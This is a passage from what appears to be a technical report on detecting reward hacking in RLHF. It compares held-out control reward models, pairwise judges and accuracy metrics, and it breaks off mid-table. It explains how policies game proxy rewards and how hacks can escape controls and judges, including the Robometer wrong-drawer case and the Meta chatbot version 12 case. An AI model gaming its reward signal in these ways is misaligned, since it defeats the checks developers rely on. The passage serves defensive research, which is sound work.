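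Wang and colleagues report that what they call the regulator's capacity has a large effect, but they varied the amount of training data, not the number of parameters. They trained proxies on 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 preference pairs and used each to select the best of 64 responses. As the training data increased, the capture index, which is the unconfirmed share of the proxy's gain, fell from 0.42 to 0.25 and then to 0.17, averaged over nine combinations of policy and proxy family.

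This supports the idea that a better-trained reward model has fewer errors to exploit. It doesn't show that a larger control detects more hacking, because all the proxies had 1 to 2 billion parameters and the gold reward models used for checking stayed the same throughout. If the unconfirmed gain came entirely from ordinary noise, the three values would correspond to correlations of 0.58, 0.75 and 0.83 between the proxy and gold scores.

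Parameter count is also an unreliable guide to accuracy. When each proxy was trained on 20,000 pairs, the Qwen-based one reached 86.6% accuracy, the Llama-based one 79.7%, and the one based on OLMo, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, 78.6%. To get a Qwen proxy no more accurate than the other two, Wang and colleagues had to cut its training data to 3,000 pairs. The Qwen model has 1.7 billion parameters and the others about 1 billion, but differences in pretraining could explain some or all of its advantage. A developer should therefore test whether a larger control is more accurate than the proxy.

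### A control related to the policy

A control can also be related to the policy whose responses it scores. In WARM, both were PaLM-XS models. Wang and colleagues studied whether a policy exploits a proxy reward model more easily when the two come from the same family.

Proxies from the policy's own family showed a fixed bias toward its responses but no extra exploitation. Relative to the gold score, they scored those responses about 0.1 standard deviations higher than proxies from other families did. This bias was present before any selection and barely changed as the number of candidate responses rose to 256. The capture index differed by at most 2.7 percentage points between same-family and other-family proxies, and by only 0.6 points when the proxies were matched for accuracy.

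Reinforcement learning gave the policy a chance to learn the weaknesses of a related proxy, but this didn't increase exploitation either. At a KL divergence of 4, the difference in capture index was 0.002, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.10, so a modest effect is still possible there. The difference stayed within about 0.02 of zero up to a KL divergence of 64.

Part of the bias arose because the proxies overrated responses to which their own base models assigned high probability. The effect was stronger when the policy came from the same family. All the proxies were trained on equal shares of responses from the three families, so the preference data didn't favour one family's writing. If a developer's preference pairs all come from one family, the data could also favour that family's writing.

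None of these experiments used a control related to the policy, but the results suggest that using one would do limited harm. A constant bias of 0.1 raises the policy's starting control score and every later score equally, so it cancels when the developer measures gains from the start. It doesn't cancel when the developer compares policies from different families, so a Qwen control could score a Qwen policy slightly higher than an equally good Llama policy.

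The bias may also change during training. At a KL divergence of 4, it was 0.13 standard deviations under reinforcement learning and 0.07 under best-of-n. A shift of that size could reverse the order of two nearly tied checkpoints, but it couldn't produce a large fall. WARM's policies reached KL divergences of about 1,000, where the size of the bias is unknown.

### Whether stronger models make the same mistakes

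A model from another company may still share many of the proxy's errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined how often language models give the same wrong answer. They used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, where identical wrong answers are easy to count:

| Leaderboard | Models | Same answer when both are wrong | Expected from random guessing |
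|---|---|---|---|
| Helm (Stanford University) | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard (Hugging Face) | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company or were more accurate. On HELM, according to a fitted statistical model, the agreement rate was about 14 percentage points higher for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, but only 2 points higher for two models from the same company. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same increase in accuracy added 5 points, a shared company added 7, and a shared architecture added 8.

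Models from different companies can also make nearly the same errors. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. A developer who picked one as a control for the other because the companies differed would have had almost no independent check.

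In their third dataset, twenty language models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, a task closer to what reward models do. Kim and colleagues subtracted a human rating from each model's rating. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these differences had a correlation of about 0.65. If two reward models' errors were equally large and had the same correlation, the control would hide about 65% of the unearned gain. The true correlation between the models' errors may be lower, because any mistake in the human rating affects both differences and raises their correlation.

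Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Their measure corrects for the fact that two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right. The basic idea is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

A simple version of the similarity measure counts only whether each answer is right or wrong. Two unrelated models with 90% accuracy should both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, for an expected agreement of 82%. If two models with that accuracy agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this by treating different wrong answers as disagreements and using the probability each model gave to every option.

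The next experiment tested whether similarity affects judgement. Nine language models marked free-text answers from other models as right or wrong, without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after a correction for accuracy. For example, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% for a much larger Llama model, although the small Qwen model had scored lower on the multiple-choice version of the questions (41%, compared with 51% for the Llama model).

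These findings weaken the case for a larger control but don't overturn it. In the noise model, halving the standard deviation of the control's errors halves the hidden share if the correlation stays the same. If the correlation also rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the hidden share falls from 50% to 35% instead of 25%. The correlation would have to double to cancel the whole benefit.

Neither study measured this trade-off for reward models. The leaderboard questions each have one correct answer, while reward models often err about length, tone or formatting. Both studies also date from the first half of 2025, so they don't show how similar current models' errors are.

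### An experiment to separate size from pretraining

The WARM control differed from the proxies in both size and pretraining. Ramé and colleagues didn't test a control that differed in only one, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed. The T5-XXL control has the same problem.

An experiment with four controls could separate the effects of size and pretraining. Two would be the same size as the proxy and two would be larger. At each size, one would be pretrained on the same text as the proxy and the other on different text. All four would train on the same preference pairs, labeled by an unrelated gold model so that the experimenter knows the true gain.

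Even the control most like the proxy should come from a separate pretraining run from the proxy. A larger model can't share the proxy's checkpoint, so if this control did, the comparison would mix the effect of size with the effect of a shared run. The 15 pretrained T5 models that Eisenstein and colleagues released would supply the proxy and the two related controls. The experimenter would still need models of both sizes pretrained on different text, ideally with the same architecture.

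The policy would train against the proxy alone. Because controls don't affect training, all four could score the same saved responses, and adding them would cost little compared with training the policy. After putting the scores on a common scale, the experimenter would calculate

hidden share = (control gain − gold gain) / (proxy gain − gold gain).

If the proxy gained 2.0 points, the gold score 1.0 and the control 1.6, the control would have hidden 0.6 / 1.0, or 60% of the unearned gain. The four results might look like this:

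| | Same pretraining text as the proxy | Different pretraining text |
|---|---|---|
| Same size as the proxy | 60% | 30% |
| Larger than the proxy | 50% | 10% |

In this invented case, different pretraining lowers the hidden share by 30 percentage points at the smaller size and 40 at the larger, an average of 35. Increasing the size lowers it by 10 points when the pretraining text is the same and 20 when it differs, an average of 15. Size helps more here when the pretraining also differs, which an experiment with only the larger, differently pretrained control could not show.

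One set of runs wouldn't be enough, because the different pretraining text might simply produce better models. The experimenter should repeat everything with a proxy pretrained on that text, so that the related and unrelated controls swap roles. Using several training seeds would show whether the differences exceed ordinary variation between runs. The experimenter could also match the controls' accuracy by giving the larger ones fewer preference pairs, as Wang and colleagues did with their Qwen proxy. If the larger controls then lost their advantage, they had probably helped because they were more accurate.

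Until someone runs this experiment, the direct evidence is stronger for different pretraining than for size, because the T5 experiments varied pretraining alone. A developer choosing between a larger model from the proxy's family and an equally accurate one from another family should probably choose the latter.

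## Average control scores compared with pairwise win rates

Developers commonly compare the quality of two policies' responses in one of two ways. They can score every response with the control and compare the policies' averages, or they can have a pairwise judge read both policies' responses to each prompt and calculate a win rate, which is how often the judge picks the first policy's response. The two methods usually agree, but a policy can have the higher average and still lose most of the comparisons.

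### What each summary needs and costs

A developer has to put average control scores on a scale, as described earlier. A win rate always runs from 0 to 100%, with 50% meaning a tie, but it depends on the reference policy. The same policy can win 99% of the time against one reference and 50% against another.

Suppose a training run produces 60 checkpoints and each answers 1,000 prompts. The control must score 60,000 responses. The developer can then compare any two checkpoints by subtracting their average scores. A judge that reads every pair of responses in both orders needs 120,000 judgments to compare the checkpoints with a single reference, and 3.54 million to compare them all with one another.

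Eisenstein and colleagues sampled eight verdicts in each order for every prompt and took a majority vote. They used the judge only with their largest proxies because it was expensive. Short verdicts can now be very cheap. Wang and colleagues paid $0.29 for 2,100 from Claude Haiku 5.5 with reasoning turned off, and at that rate 120,000 would cost about $17.

A win rate ignores the size of each difference, so a narrow win counts as much as a large one. If the differences between two policies are small on average and normally distributed, detecting the same improvement takes about 57% more prompts with a win rate than with an average score. However, the average doesn't show whether the gain came from most prompts or from a few.

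The choice of scorer is separate from the choice between an average score and a win rate. A developer can turn control scores into a win rate by counting the prompts on which one policy's response scores higher than the other's. But a developer can't calculate an average score from a judge that only picks the better response.

### Why both policies should answer the same prompts

The constant that a reward model can add to all its scores for a prompt cancels when both policies answer that prompt, so it affects neither the average difference nor the win rate. For example, let the constant be 10 for one prompt and 0 for another:

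| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 12.0 | 1.0 | 6.50 |
| Policy B | 11.5 | 0.8 | 6.15 |
| Difference | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.35 |

Policy A leads by 0.35 points regardless of the constants. If A had answered only the first prompt and B only the second, A would have appeared to lead by 11.2 points, almost entirely because of the constant.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in Meta's training of chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team wanted to find the prompts their model handled worst, which is usually done by picking those with the lowest average reward. This proved unreliable because the scores often reflected the length of the response or the number of turns in the conversation. Variation among the scores for a single prompt is a safer measure, since the constant they share cancels there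 too.

Even after the constants cancel, prompts can have unequal weight in the average difference. If a control's scores are more spread out on long conversations than on short ones, the long conversations will count for more.

### Two cases in which the summaries disagree

Here are two invented examples that each compare a new policy with an old one on ten prompts. Each difference is the new policy's control score minus the old policy's.

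| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Differences | +0.2 on nine prompts, −5 on one | +3 on four prompts, −0.5 on six |
| Sum | 1.8 − 5 = −3.2 | 12 − 3 = +9 |
| Average difference | −0.32 | +0.9 |
| Win rate | 90% | 40% |

In the first case, the new policy might word nine summaries slightly better and fill the tenth with repeated text. In the second, it might solve four problems that the old policy couldn't, but write the other six answers a little less smoothly. Many developers would choose the policy with the higher average score in both cases, because they care more about the large differences than the small ones.

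The Bradley-Terry model offers a compromise by turning each difference into a predicted probability that people prefer the new response. A difference of 0.2 gives 55%, and −5 gives 0.7%. Averaging these probabilities over the ten prompts gives 50% in the first case and 61% in the second. The win rate was 90% because it counted nine near-ties as full wins.

But the average depends on the sizes of the control's scores, which may be wrong on unusual text. The −5 could come from a serious failure by the policy or from a large scoring error by the control, and one such error can reverse the sign of the average. The win rate is much less sensitive, because one wrong score can change the result on at most one prompt.

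The average control score and the pairwise win rate are therefore good at detecting different kinds of hacking. A hack that ruins a few responses can lower the average while the win rate stays high. If a hack instead makes nearly every response slightly worse, the win rate can fall sharply while the average hardly moves. When the two measures disagree, the developer should plot the score differences for individual prompts and read the responses with the largest differences in either direction.

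### Saturation and the choice of reference

A win rate stops being informative as it nears 100%. Suppose the differences between a policy and its reference are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s. The win rate is then Φ(m/s), where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value:

| Average lead over the reference, m/s | Win rate | Losses per 1,000 prompts |
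|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 84.1% | 159 |
| 2.0 | 97.7% | 23 |
| 2.88 | 99.8% | 2 |
| 3.5 | 99.98% | 0.2 |

The last two policies differ by 0.62 standard deviations, a large improvement, but their win rates would be almost impossible to tell apart with 1,000 prompts. Comparing the two policies directly solves this problem, because the better one would win about 73% of the time if the differences between their scores also had a standard deviation of s.

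An average control score doesn't saturate in this way, although a control that gives all good answers nearly the same score has a similar problem. A strong reference is no use for ranking weak policies, because they will all lose to it nearly every time. It makes sense to track every checkpoint with the control and have a judge compare the few best ones with a strong reference.

Even then, the ranking can depend on the reference, because win rates can go in a circle. Suppose three policies answer three prompts and receive these scores:

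| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Policy B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Policy C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

A beats B on two prompts out of three, B beats C on two out of three, and C beats A on two out of three. So A looks best when B is the reference, but C looks best when A is the reference. Average scores can't form a cycle like this, and here all three averages are equal.

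### Win rates in the WARM experiments

Ramé and colleagues used PaLM-L as the pairwise judge and showed it each pair in both orders. In best-of-n selection from the T5 summaries, those chosen by WARM beat randomly chosen ones up to 92.5% of the time. Summaries chosen by every other selection method won less than half the time against those chosen by WARM with M = 6.

For reinforcement learning, they compared the policies with three references. The policy trained against WARM with M = 6 for 3,500 steps did as follows:

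| Reference policy | Result for the WARM policy |
|---|---|
| The starting policy | Won 99.8%, the highest of any policy |
| The WARM policy itself | No other policy beat it |
| The policy trained against the best single reward model for 3,000 steps | Won 79.4% |

The 99.8% win rate shows that training greatly improved the summaries as judged by PaLM-L, but it is weak evidence for the value of WARM, because all the trained policies beat the starting policy. The second and third references are more useful for comparing proxies.

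The 79.4% win rate in the paper's abstract compares policies from different points in training, at 3,500 and 3,000 steps. This is reasonable if each policy was near its best step, since a developer would stop each run at a different time, but it doesn't describe the whole of training. Ramé and colleagues also compared the two kinds of policy at equal numbers of steps, under three strengths of KL penalty. WARM's win rates there ranged from roughly 20% to 80%, so it lost some of the comparisons.

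### What agreement with the judge is worth

Ramé and colleagues say on the paper's Hugging Face page that the control's absolute scores are "consistent with" the judge's preferences, but they don't give a figure for how often the two agree. WARM beats the individual reward models and the ensemble on both measures. The agreement is less clear for M = 10. Ramé and colleagues describe the control scores as improving with M, but in the PaLM-L comparisons, raising M from 6 to 10 delayed hacking without improving the best policy.

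PaLM-L had also labelled the pairs that trained the control, so some agreement was to be expected. How much the agreement adds depends on where an error comes from:

- **The proxy alone.** If only the proxy overrates a style of summary, both the control and PaLM-L can reveal it.
- **Learning from the labels.** PaLM-L might prefer slightly longer summaries in the training pairs, and both reward models might then learn that longer is always better. PaLM-L could still reject a badly padded summary when it reads one. In this case the judge reveals an error that the control misses.
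- **The labeller.** If PaLM-L fails to notice invented details, its labels teach both reward models to ignore them, and PaLM-L will overlook them again as the judge.

Agreement between the control and PaLM-L is therefore some evidence against the second kind of error, but not against the third. Testing for the third would require human judges, or a model judge that had no part in labelling the data.

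### Changing the summary and changing the scorer

Eisenstein and colleagues reported three measures that help separate the effect of the summary statistic (average score or win rate) from the effect of the scorer. They reported the average score from T5-XXL, their control, and win rates from both T5-XXL and PaLM 2. The T5-XXL win rate is the share of prompts on which T5-XXL scored the policy's response above the starting policy's.

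The two T5-XXL measures nearly always ranked the proxies in the same order. These are some of the results for choosing the best of 64 Reddit summaries:

| Proxy used for selection | Average T5-XXL score | T5-XXL win rate |
|---|---|---|
| One model, 220 million parameters | −0.24 | 68.5% |
| One model, 770 million parameters | 0.28 | 79.2% |
| One model, 3 billion parameters | 0.59 | 85.3% |
| Average of five differently pretrained models, 3 billion parameters each | 0.83 | 90.0% |

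Methods ranked in a different order on the two measures only when their results were close. For instance, one way of combining five models had an average control score of 0.348 and a win rate of 81.3%, while another had 0.343 and 81.6%.

This agreement may be weaker under reinforcement learning. In best-of-n, every candidate comes from the starting policy, so a disastrous response like the one in the first invented case is less likely.

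Changing the scorer made a bigger difference than switching from average scores to win rates, because PaLM 2 detected hacking that T5-XXL missed. Turning T5-XXL's scores into a win rate wouldn't have removed the errors it shared with the proxies.

### How often judges agree with a gold score

Wang and colleagues measured agreement directly on 444 pairs of responses. Their two Gemma 4 judges picked the response with the higher gold score 85.4% and 86.4% of the time. The two gold reward models are closely related, but even they agreed on only 91.4% of the pairs. Claude Haiku 5.5 often changed its answer when the order of the responses changed. It agreed with the gold score on 87.0% of the pairs it decided, or about 79% if the pairs where it changed its answer count as half agreement.

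The effect of such disagreement on a win rate depends on which policy it favours. Suppose a judge disagrees with the gold score on 14% of pairs, whichever policy wrote the better response. A policy that should win 75% of the time will then win

0.75 × 0.86 + 0.25 × 0.14 = 68%.

The policy's lead shrinks, but a better policy still gets a higher win rate. If every disagreement instead favours the policy with longer answers, that policy will win 64% of comparisons against an equally good one, when it should win half. The agreement rate is 86% in both examples, so a developer also needs to know what the disagreements have in common.

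The judges and the gold score ranked several of Wang and colleagues' final policies differently:

| Training reward | Average gold score | Judges' win rate over the starting policy | Average response length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold score only | 2.24 | 75.7% | 525 |
| Random audits of 20% of responses | 1.90 | 71.4% | 504 |
| Lower of two proxy scores | 1.78 | 61.4% | 728 |
| Proxy only | 1.67 | 66.6% | 424 |
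| Targeted audits | 1.67 | 73.1% | 470 |
| Proxy with a length penalty | 1.27 | 60.4% | 152 |

The best and worst policies are the same under both measures, but the order of those in between differs. Targeted audits gave an average gold score no higher than training on the proxy alone, but a win rate 6.5 percentage points higher. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the win rates varied little between runs, so this is unlikely to be due to chance. Taking the lower of two proxy scores had the opposite effect.

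It isn't clear whether the choice of summary (average or win rate) or the scorer caused these disagreements, because both changed at once. The judges also compared responses to only 300 prompts, while the gold averages used 500. Calculating a win rate from the gold scores on the same 300 prompts would help separate these explanations. If the gold win rate also favoured targeted audits, the choice of summary would explain much of the disagreement. If it didn't, the judges and the gold models probably assess responses by different criteria.

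### Pointwise and pairwise reward models at Meta

Some developers train a model specifically to compare responses. Nie and colleagues trained two kinds of reward model from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The pointwise model scores a single response, like the reward models discussed so far. The pairwise model reads two responses together and predicts which is better. During training, they randomized whether the preferred response came first or second.

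Nie and colleagues used the pointwise scores to guide reinforcement learning. For evaluation, they used both the pointwise and pairwise models to calculate win rates over the previous version of the chatbot, a practice they say helps limit reward hacking. The pairwise model was slightly more accurate than the pointwise one on pairs where three annotators agreed.

These win rates are a weaker check than a control. The pointwise model is the proxy itself, so turning its scores into a win rate doesn't make it independent. The pairwise model wasn't used in reinforcement learning, but it has the same size and pretraining as the proxy and was trained on the same kind of preference data. It can reveal errors that come from scoring responses one at a time, but it will probably share many of the proxy's other errors.

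Before the product's launch, Nie and colleagues also had people compare successive versions. People preferred each new version to the previous one 50.2% to 52.5% of the time, while the reward model's win rates were 53.6% to 57.6%. Reward hacking could explain the difference, but so could the way wins were counted. The reward model's win rate counts a response with a predicted 55% chance of being preferred as a full win, while people would choose it only 55% of the time. People also judged live conversations, whereas the reward model scored responses to fixed prompts.

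Version 12, after the launch, was the clearest failure. On prompts from ordinary users, the reward model preferred it to the previous version 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. On prompts from internal testing, its win rate was only 43.7%. In a seven-day test with real users, engagement breadth (roughly how many people used the chatbots) rose by 0.05%, and engagement depth (how much those people used them) fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had overfitted to the reward model.

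They now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning and aim for about 60%. The rule makes sense when each version differs only slightly from the last, since a sudden large win may mean that the policy has found an error to exploit. But the limit is based on a handful of releases and one clear failure, and it applies only to comparisons with the previous version. It therefore gives no reason to suspect WARM's 79.4% win rate against a policy trained with a different proxy.

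Using the previous version as the reference avoids saturation, but the reference changes with every release. A series of narrow wins doesn't guarantee that the latest version beats the first, because win rates aren't always transitive. Nie and colleagues also had people compare the early versions with GPT-4o, a fixed reference. The win rate against it rose from 37.4% for version 3 to 46.2% for version 7.

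### Position and length bias in judges

Pairwise judges still favour responses in certain positions. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the larger Gemma 4 judge gave the first response an average 59% chance of being better. If the new policy's response had always come first, two equally good policies would have appeared to differ by 18 percentage points. Showing each pair in both orders removes this advantage from the average.

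Individual pairwise verdicts are not reliable, because they sometimes depend on the order of the responses. The two Gemma 4 judges picked the same position in both orders for roughly 15% to 17% of pairs, and Claude Haiku 5.5 did so for 24%. Claude was the least consistent of the three judges but had the smallest overall position bias, because its choices were split almost evenly between first and second position. Control scores have no position bias, because each response is scored alone.

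Length bias affects both kinds of scorer, as the earlier examples of padding showed, and switching the order of the responses doesn't correct it. The Gemma 4 judges don't seem to always reward length, since the policies with the shortest and longest responses had the lowest win rates in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Those policies probably differed in quality too, so the result doesn't rule out a length bias.

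A developer can check for length bias by calculating the win rate separately for pairs of similar length. If a policy wins 70% of all comparisons but only 52% of the similar-length ones, most of its lead is tied to length. The longer answers may still be better, so someone should read a sample to see whether the extra text is useful.

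## What pairwise accuracy says about a control

Developers usually justify trusting a reward model by citing its pairwise accuracy, the share of labelled pairs in which it scores the preferred response higher. High accuracy shows that a control has learned much of the labeller's preferences, but not that it will detect a policy exploiting the proxy reward model, because the test pairs may contain few of the responses that exploitation produces.

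### The accuracy figures in WARM

On the 92,000 test pairs that Ramé and colleagues built from PaLM-XS summaries, single proxies reached about 76% accuracy and the control reached 80.1%. The test labels presumably came from PaLM-L, like the training labels. The control's choice therefore differed from the labeller's on about one pair in five, and a single proxy's choice differed on about one in four. The sampling error on 92,000 pairs is about 0.14 percentage points, which is too small to explain the control's lead.

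An accuracy of 80.1% may understate or overstate how good the control is. If 10% of the labels were wrong at random, a perfect reward model would score only 90%, and one that was right 87.6% of the time would score 80.1%. But if PaLM-L consistently prefers responses with a certain flaw, a control that has learned the same preference scores higher because of it.

The choice of test pairs also affects measured accuracy. After Ramé and colleagues swapped a quarter of the training labels, their proxies scored about 77% on validation pairs from the original dataset but only about 71% on the PaLM-XS summaries. Testing on unfamiliar summaries, some from policies trained with reinforcement learning, was therefore a strength of their design. Still, 80.1% is an average over all those policies, so a control could reach it by doing well on summaries from the untrained policies and badly on the rest.

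Accuracy wasn't even a reliable way to rank the proxies. The less accurate of the two best proxies did better in the best-of-n test on T5 summaries, but this is only one reversal between two models that were probably close in accuracy, so it is weak evidence on its own.

### How a good average can hide a hack

Suppose in 1% of the test pairs, one response contains a particular hack, such as a confident closing sentence that adds nothing. The labeller always prefers the other response, and the control always prefers the hacked one. If the control is right on 80.9% of the remaining pairs, its overall accuracy is 0.99 × 80.9%, or 80.1%. Correcting its error on the hacked pairs would raise its overall accuracy by only one percentage point.

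Suppose a policy trains against a proxy with the same error until 80% of its responses contain the hack. The developer compares them with responses from the starting policy, which rarely uses the hack. The control is wrong on the 80% of pairs where only the new response contains the hack and right on 80.9% of the others, so its accuracy is about 16%. A control with random errors would be right about 80% of the time.

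A large test set doesn't solve this problem by itself. One percent of 92,000 pairs is 920, enough to expose the error, but only if someone knows to examine those pairs separately. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites a finding that pessimistic evaluations predict a policy's later performance better than average scores do. A developer should therefore report a control's accuracy on its worst category of pairs as well as its average.

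### A measured case in robotics

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of masking in Robometer, a reward model that scores a robot's actions from camera images and an instruction. In one task, the robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Luo and colleagues used the simulator's records to sort the attempts into successes, wrong-object failures (the robot opened the upper drawer instead) and other failures.

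They measured accuracy as the chance that a random success scores higher than a random failure. This is pairwise accuracy over every possible pair of a success and a failure. Robometer scored 0.850 overall, but only 0.539 when the failures were all wrong-object failures. The overall figure is a weighted average:

overall accuracy = λ × accuracy against wrong-object failures + (1 − λ) × accuracy against other failures,

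where λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object. Before training, 17.2% of attempts succeeded and 14.1% were wrong-object failures, so λ was about 0.17. The accuracy against other failures must then have been about 0.91. Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, its overall accuracy would still have been about 0.76.

Luo and colleagues trained the robot's policy against Robometer, against another reward model called RoboReward-8B, and against the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete. The changes were:

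| Training reward | Successes | Wrong-object failures | Average Robometer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points | +0.137 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 points | +11.6 points | +0.057 |
| Simulator's completion record | +13.9 points | +1.6 points | +0.062 |

Robometer training made the robot succeed more often but raised wrong-object failures from 14% to 25%. On a physical robot, these failures rose from 8.3% of trials to 24.2%.

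The RoboReward-8B row is the most relevant to controls, because Robometer took no part in that training. Robometer's average score for that policy rose by 0.057, almost as much as it did for the policy trained on the simulator's record. A developer using Robometer as a control would have seen two similar improvements, even though the RoboReward-8B policy had mostly learned to open the wrong drawer more often, while the other had mostly learned the task. The uncertainty on each score change is about 0.03, so the two gains may differ somewhat.

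A standard result about training with a KL penalty explains this. The best policy under the penalty multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r/β), where r is the response's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Under light optimisation, a type of outcome therefore becomes more common if its average reward is above the average of the outcomes it can replace. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all attempts, so training against it encouraged both successes and wrong-object failures, mostly at the expense of attempts that achieved little.

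A reward model can therefore rank successes above a certain kind of failure and still encourage that failure. In further drawer experiments with a more restricted form of training, Robometer's accuracy at ranking successes above wrong-object failures correlated only 0.10 with the change in those failures. The gap between the average score of wrong-object failures and the overall average correlated 0.80 with the same change.

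The same result shows that a small scoring error can make a hack common. If about 0.5% of responses use the hack, about 1% of pairs contain one hacked response. When the hack adds a fixed bonus to the proxy score and is unrelated to the rest of the score, training multiplies the odds of using it by e^(bonus/β). For 80% of responses to use it, the odds must rise about 800-fold, which requires a bonus of 6.7β, or 0.67 points with β at 0.1.

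### Whether accuracy predicts the result of optimisation

The most direct way to test pairwise accuracy as a metric is to optimise against many reward models and see whether the more accurate ones produce better policies. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2025) call a full training run the gold standard for testing a reward model, but say it is prohibitively expensive. They therefore try to predict the result from cheaper tests of human preference and factual correctness.

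Three studies that did run the optimisation are Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, and Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. Their results differ widely:

| Study | Reward models | Optimisation | Correlation between accuracy and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-n | 0.75 |
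| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO without a KL penalty | 0.61 |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | Useful only for spotting weak reward models |
| Razin and colleagues | 6 | Reinforcement learning, first pass through the data | −0.28 on the policy's own responses, −0.51 on other models' responses |

Wen and colleagues built ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, swapping a different share of the training labels for each. They treated each one in turn as the gold model and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 gold-proxy pairs. For each pair, they measured how much the gold score rose when they optimised against the proxy, then divided that by how much it rose when they optimised against the gold model itself. Gains of 1.2 and 2.0 points, for example, would give 0.6. More accurate proxies generally did better, but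 proxies with similar accuracy could give quite different results.

They also worked out what accuracy should imply if a proxy's errors were ordinary noise. If proxy and gold scores are jointly normal with correlation ρ, then

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π,

and the share of the proxy's gain that is real is ρ². An accuracy of 80% gives a correlation of 0.81, so about 65% of the gain would be real. At 76%, the share falls to about 53%. Some of the actual reward models were far from this curve. With one gold model, the gold score hardly fell for any proxy, while with another it fell for nearly all of them, including proxies of similar accuracy. Accuracy can therefore help predict the gap that noise should produce, but it doesn't tell a developer whether the gold score will eventually fall.

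The random label swaps probably make accuracy look more useful than it is, because they mostly make a reward model worse in general without training it to reward any particular hack.

Malik and colleagues tested reward models on 1,865 prompts, most of them with one good response and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25%. Accuracy on this test was a good predictor of how well a reward model chose among 16 responses on seven other benchmarks, but it was much less useful for predicting PPO results. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, as long as they were closely related to the policy and their training prompts resembled those used in PPO. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped because they came from a different line of post-training, even though they shared a Llama base model with the policy.

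In maths, the design of the pairs seems to matter a great deal. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* reports that scores on a test comparing one correct solution with many incorrect ones correlated strongly with the results of optimisation, while scores on the older RewardBench correlated only weakly. It recommends making the correct and incorrect solutions as similar as possible in other respects. Otherwise a reward model can pass by recognising a writing style rather than correct maths.

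### Why an accurate proxy can be a poor teacher

Razin and colleagues found negative correlations because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on their spread. If a reward model gives three typical responses 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502, it may have ranked them perfectly, but training will barely move the policy towards the best one. Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time needed to improve the policy that is proportional to the variance of the scores to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this bound tenfold.

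The experiment used a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, with a public reward model as the ground truth. Five proxy reward models were trained on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and other models' responses. A sixth used the ground-truth scores compressed into a narrow range, so it had perfect accuracy but little spread. It improved the policy much more slowly than the less accurate proxies did. After one pass through the data, the spread of a model's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in ground-truth reward, and a combination of spread and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94.

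The correlations with accuracy are negative partly because of the perfectly accurate but slow model, and Razin and colleagues caution that other sets of reward models can give a different relationship. Their measurements also come from early in training. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies than under the ground truth, and could fall because of hacking.

The spread of scores matters much less for a control, because the control isn't used to train the policy. The finding that a reward model should be closely related to the policy also concerns how well the reward model guides PPO, so it isn't a reason to avoid a control from another model family.

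A control has a different requirement, which is to put whole policies in the right order on responses that the proxy has shaped. Perfect pairwise accuracy doesn't guarantee even this. In the following invented example, two policies answer two prompts:

| | True quality, prompt 1 | True quality, prompt 2 | True average | Control scores | Control average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 and 10 | 5 |
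| Policy B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 9 and 9 | 9 |

The control correctly scores B higher on the first prompt and A higher on the second, so its accuracy is 100%. It still gives B a much higher average score than A, because it greatly overrates a mediocre answer.

Conversely, an inaccurate control can still rank policies correctly if its errors are random. As with pairwise judges, random errors shrink the better policy's measured lead without reversing it, and the developer can compensate by using more prompts. More prompts don't help if the control consistently favours the wrong policy.

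### Testing a control on early and late checkpoints

A better test of a control would use pairs in which one response comes from an early checkpoint and the other from a late one. People would choose between them without knowing which was which. The developer would then calculate the control's accuracy separately for the pairs where people preferred the early response and those where they preferred the late one. Here is an invented result for 500 pairs:

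| People preferred | Pairs | Control agreed | Control preferred the late response |
|---|---|---|---|
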